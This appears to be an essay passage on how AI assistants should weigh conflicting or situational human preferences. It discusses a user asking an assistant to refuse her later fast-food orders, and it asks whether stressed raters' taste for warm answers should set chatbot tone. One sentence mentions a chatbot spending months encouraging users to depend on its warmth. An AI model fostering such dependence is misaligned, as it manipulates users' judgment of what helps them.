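Refusal is hard to apply when a person's instructions conflict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always obeys her latest request can't help her keep a commitment, but one that always obeys the first gives her no way to end it.

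As a compromise, Alice could decide in advance how long a change of mind takes to take effect, perhaps a day. She could still refuse the correction, but a brief craving wouldn't be enough to cancel it. This wouldn't prove that her earlier self was right, and a longer delay would give that self more power over the later one.

### Warm answers

A preference for warm answers has no physical standard to check it against. Stress might count as a distorting condition, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for its effect on raters. But stress can also change what is good for a person. Bernheim and Rangel make this distinction for hunger, which they treat as part of what determines how good a meal is rather than something to ignore.

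A feeling can be relevant to one choice and irrelevant to another. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Being hungry now is a good reason to eat now, but it has little bearing on what to eat next week.

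The same reasoning applies to preferences for warmth. A grieving user who asks for a gentle answer is like someone ordering lunch while hungry. A distressed rater who decides how a chatbot should talk to everyone else is more like the workers choosing next week's snack. A developer could therefore have good reason to discount the rater's preference while respecting the user's.

Acceptance could help if a user compared a warm answer with a plainer one that contained the same information. It is less reliable after a chatbot has spent months encouraging the user to depend on its warmth. The user may sincerely approve, but so does someone who has been converted to a conspiracy theory. Using the user's opinion from before they began using the chatbot would avoid this problem, though it might leave out something they have since learned about what helps them.

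A setting that lets users choose the tone only partly avoids the difficulty if many of them keep the developer's default. About 37% of the employees in Goldin and Reck's pension data ended up with whichever arrangement was the default, and chatbot users may behave similarly.
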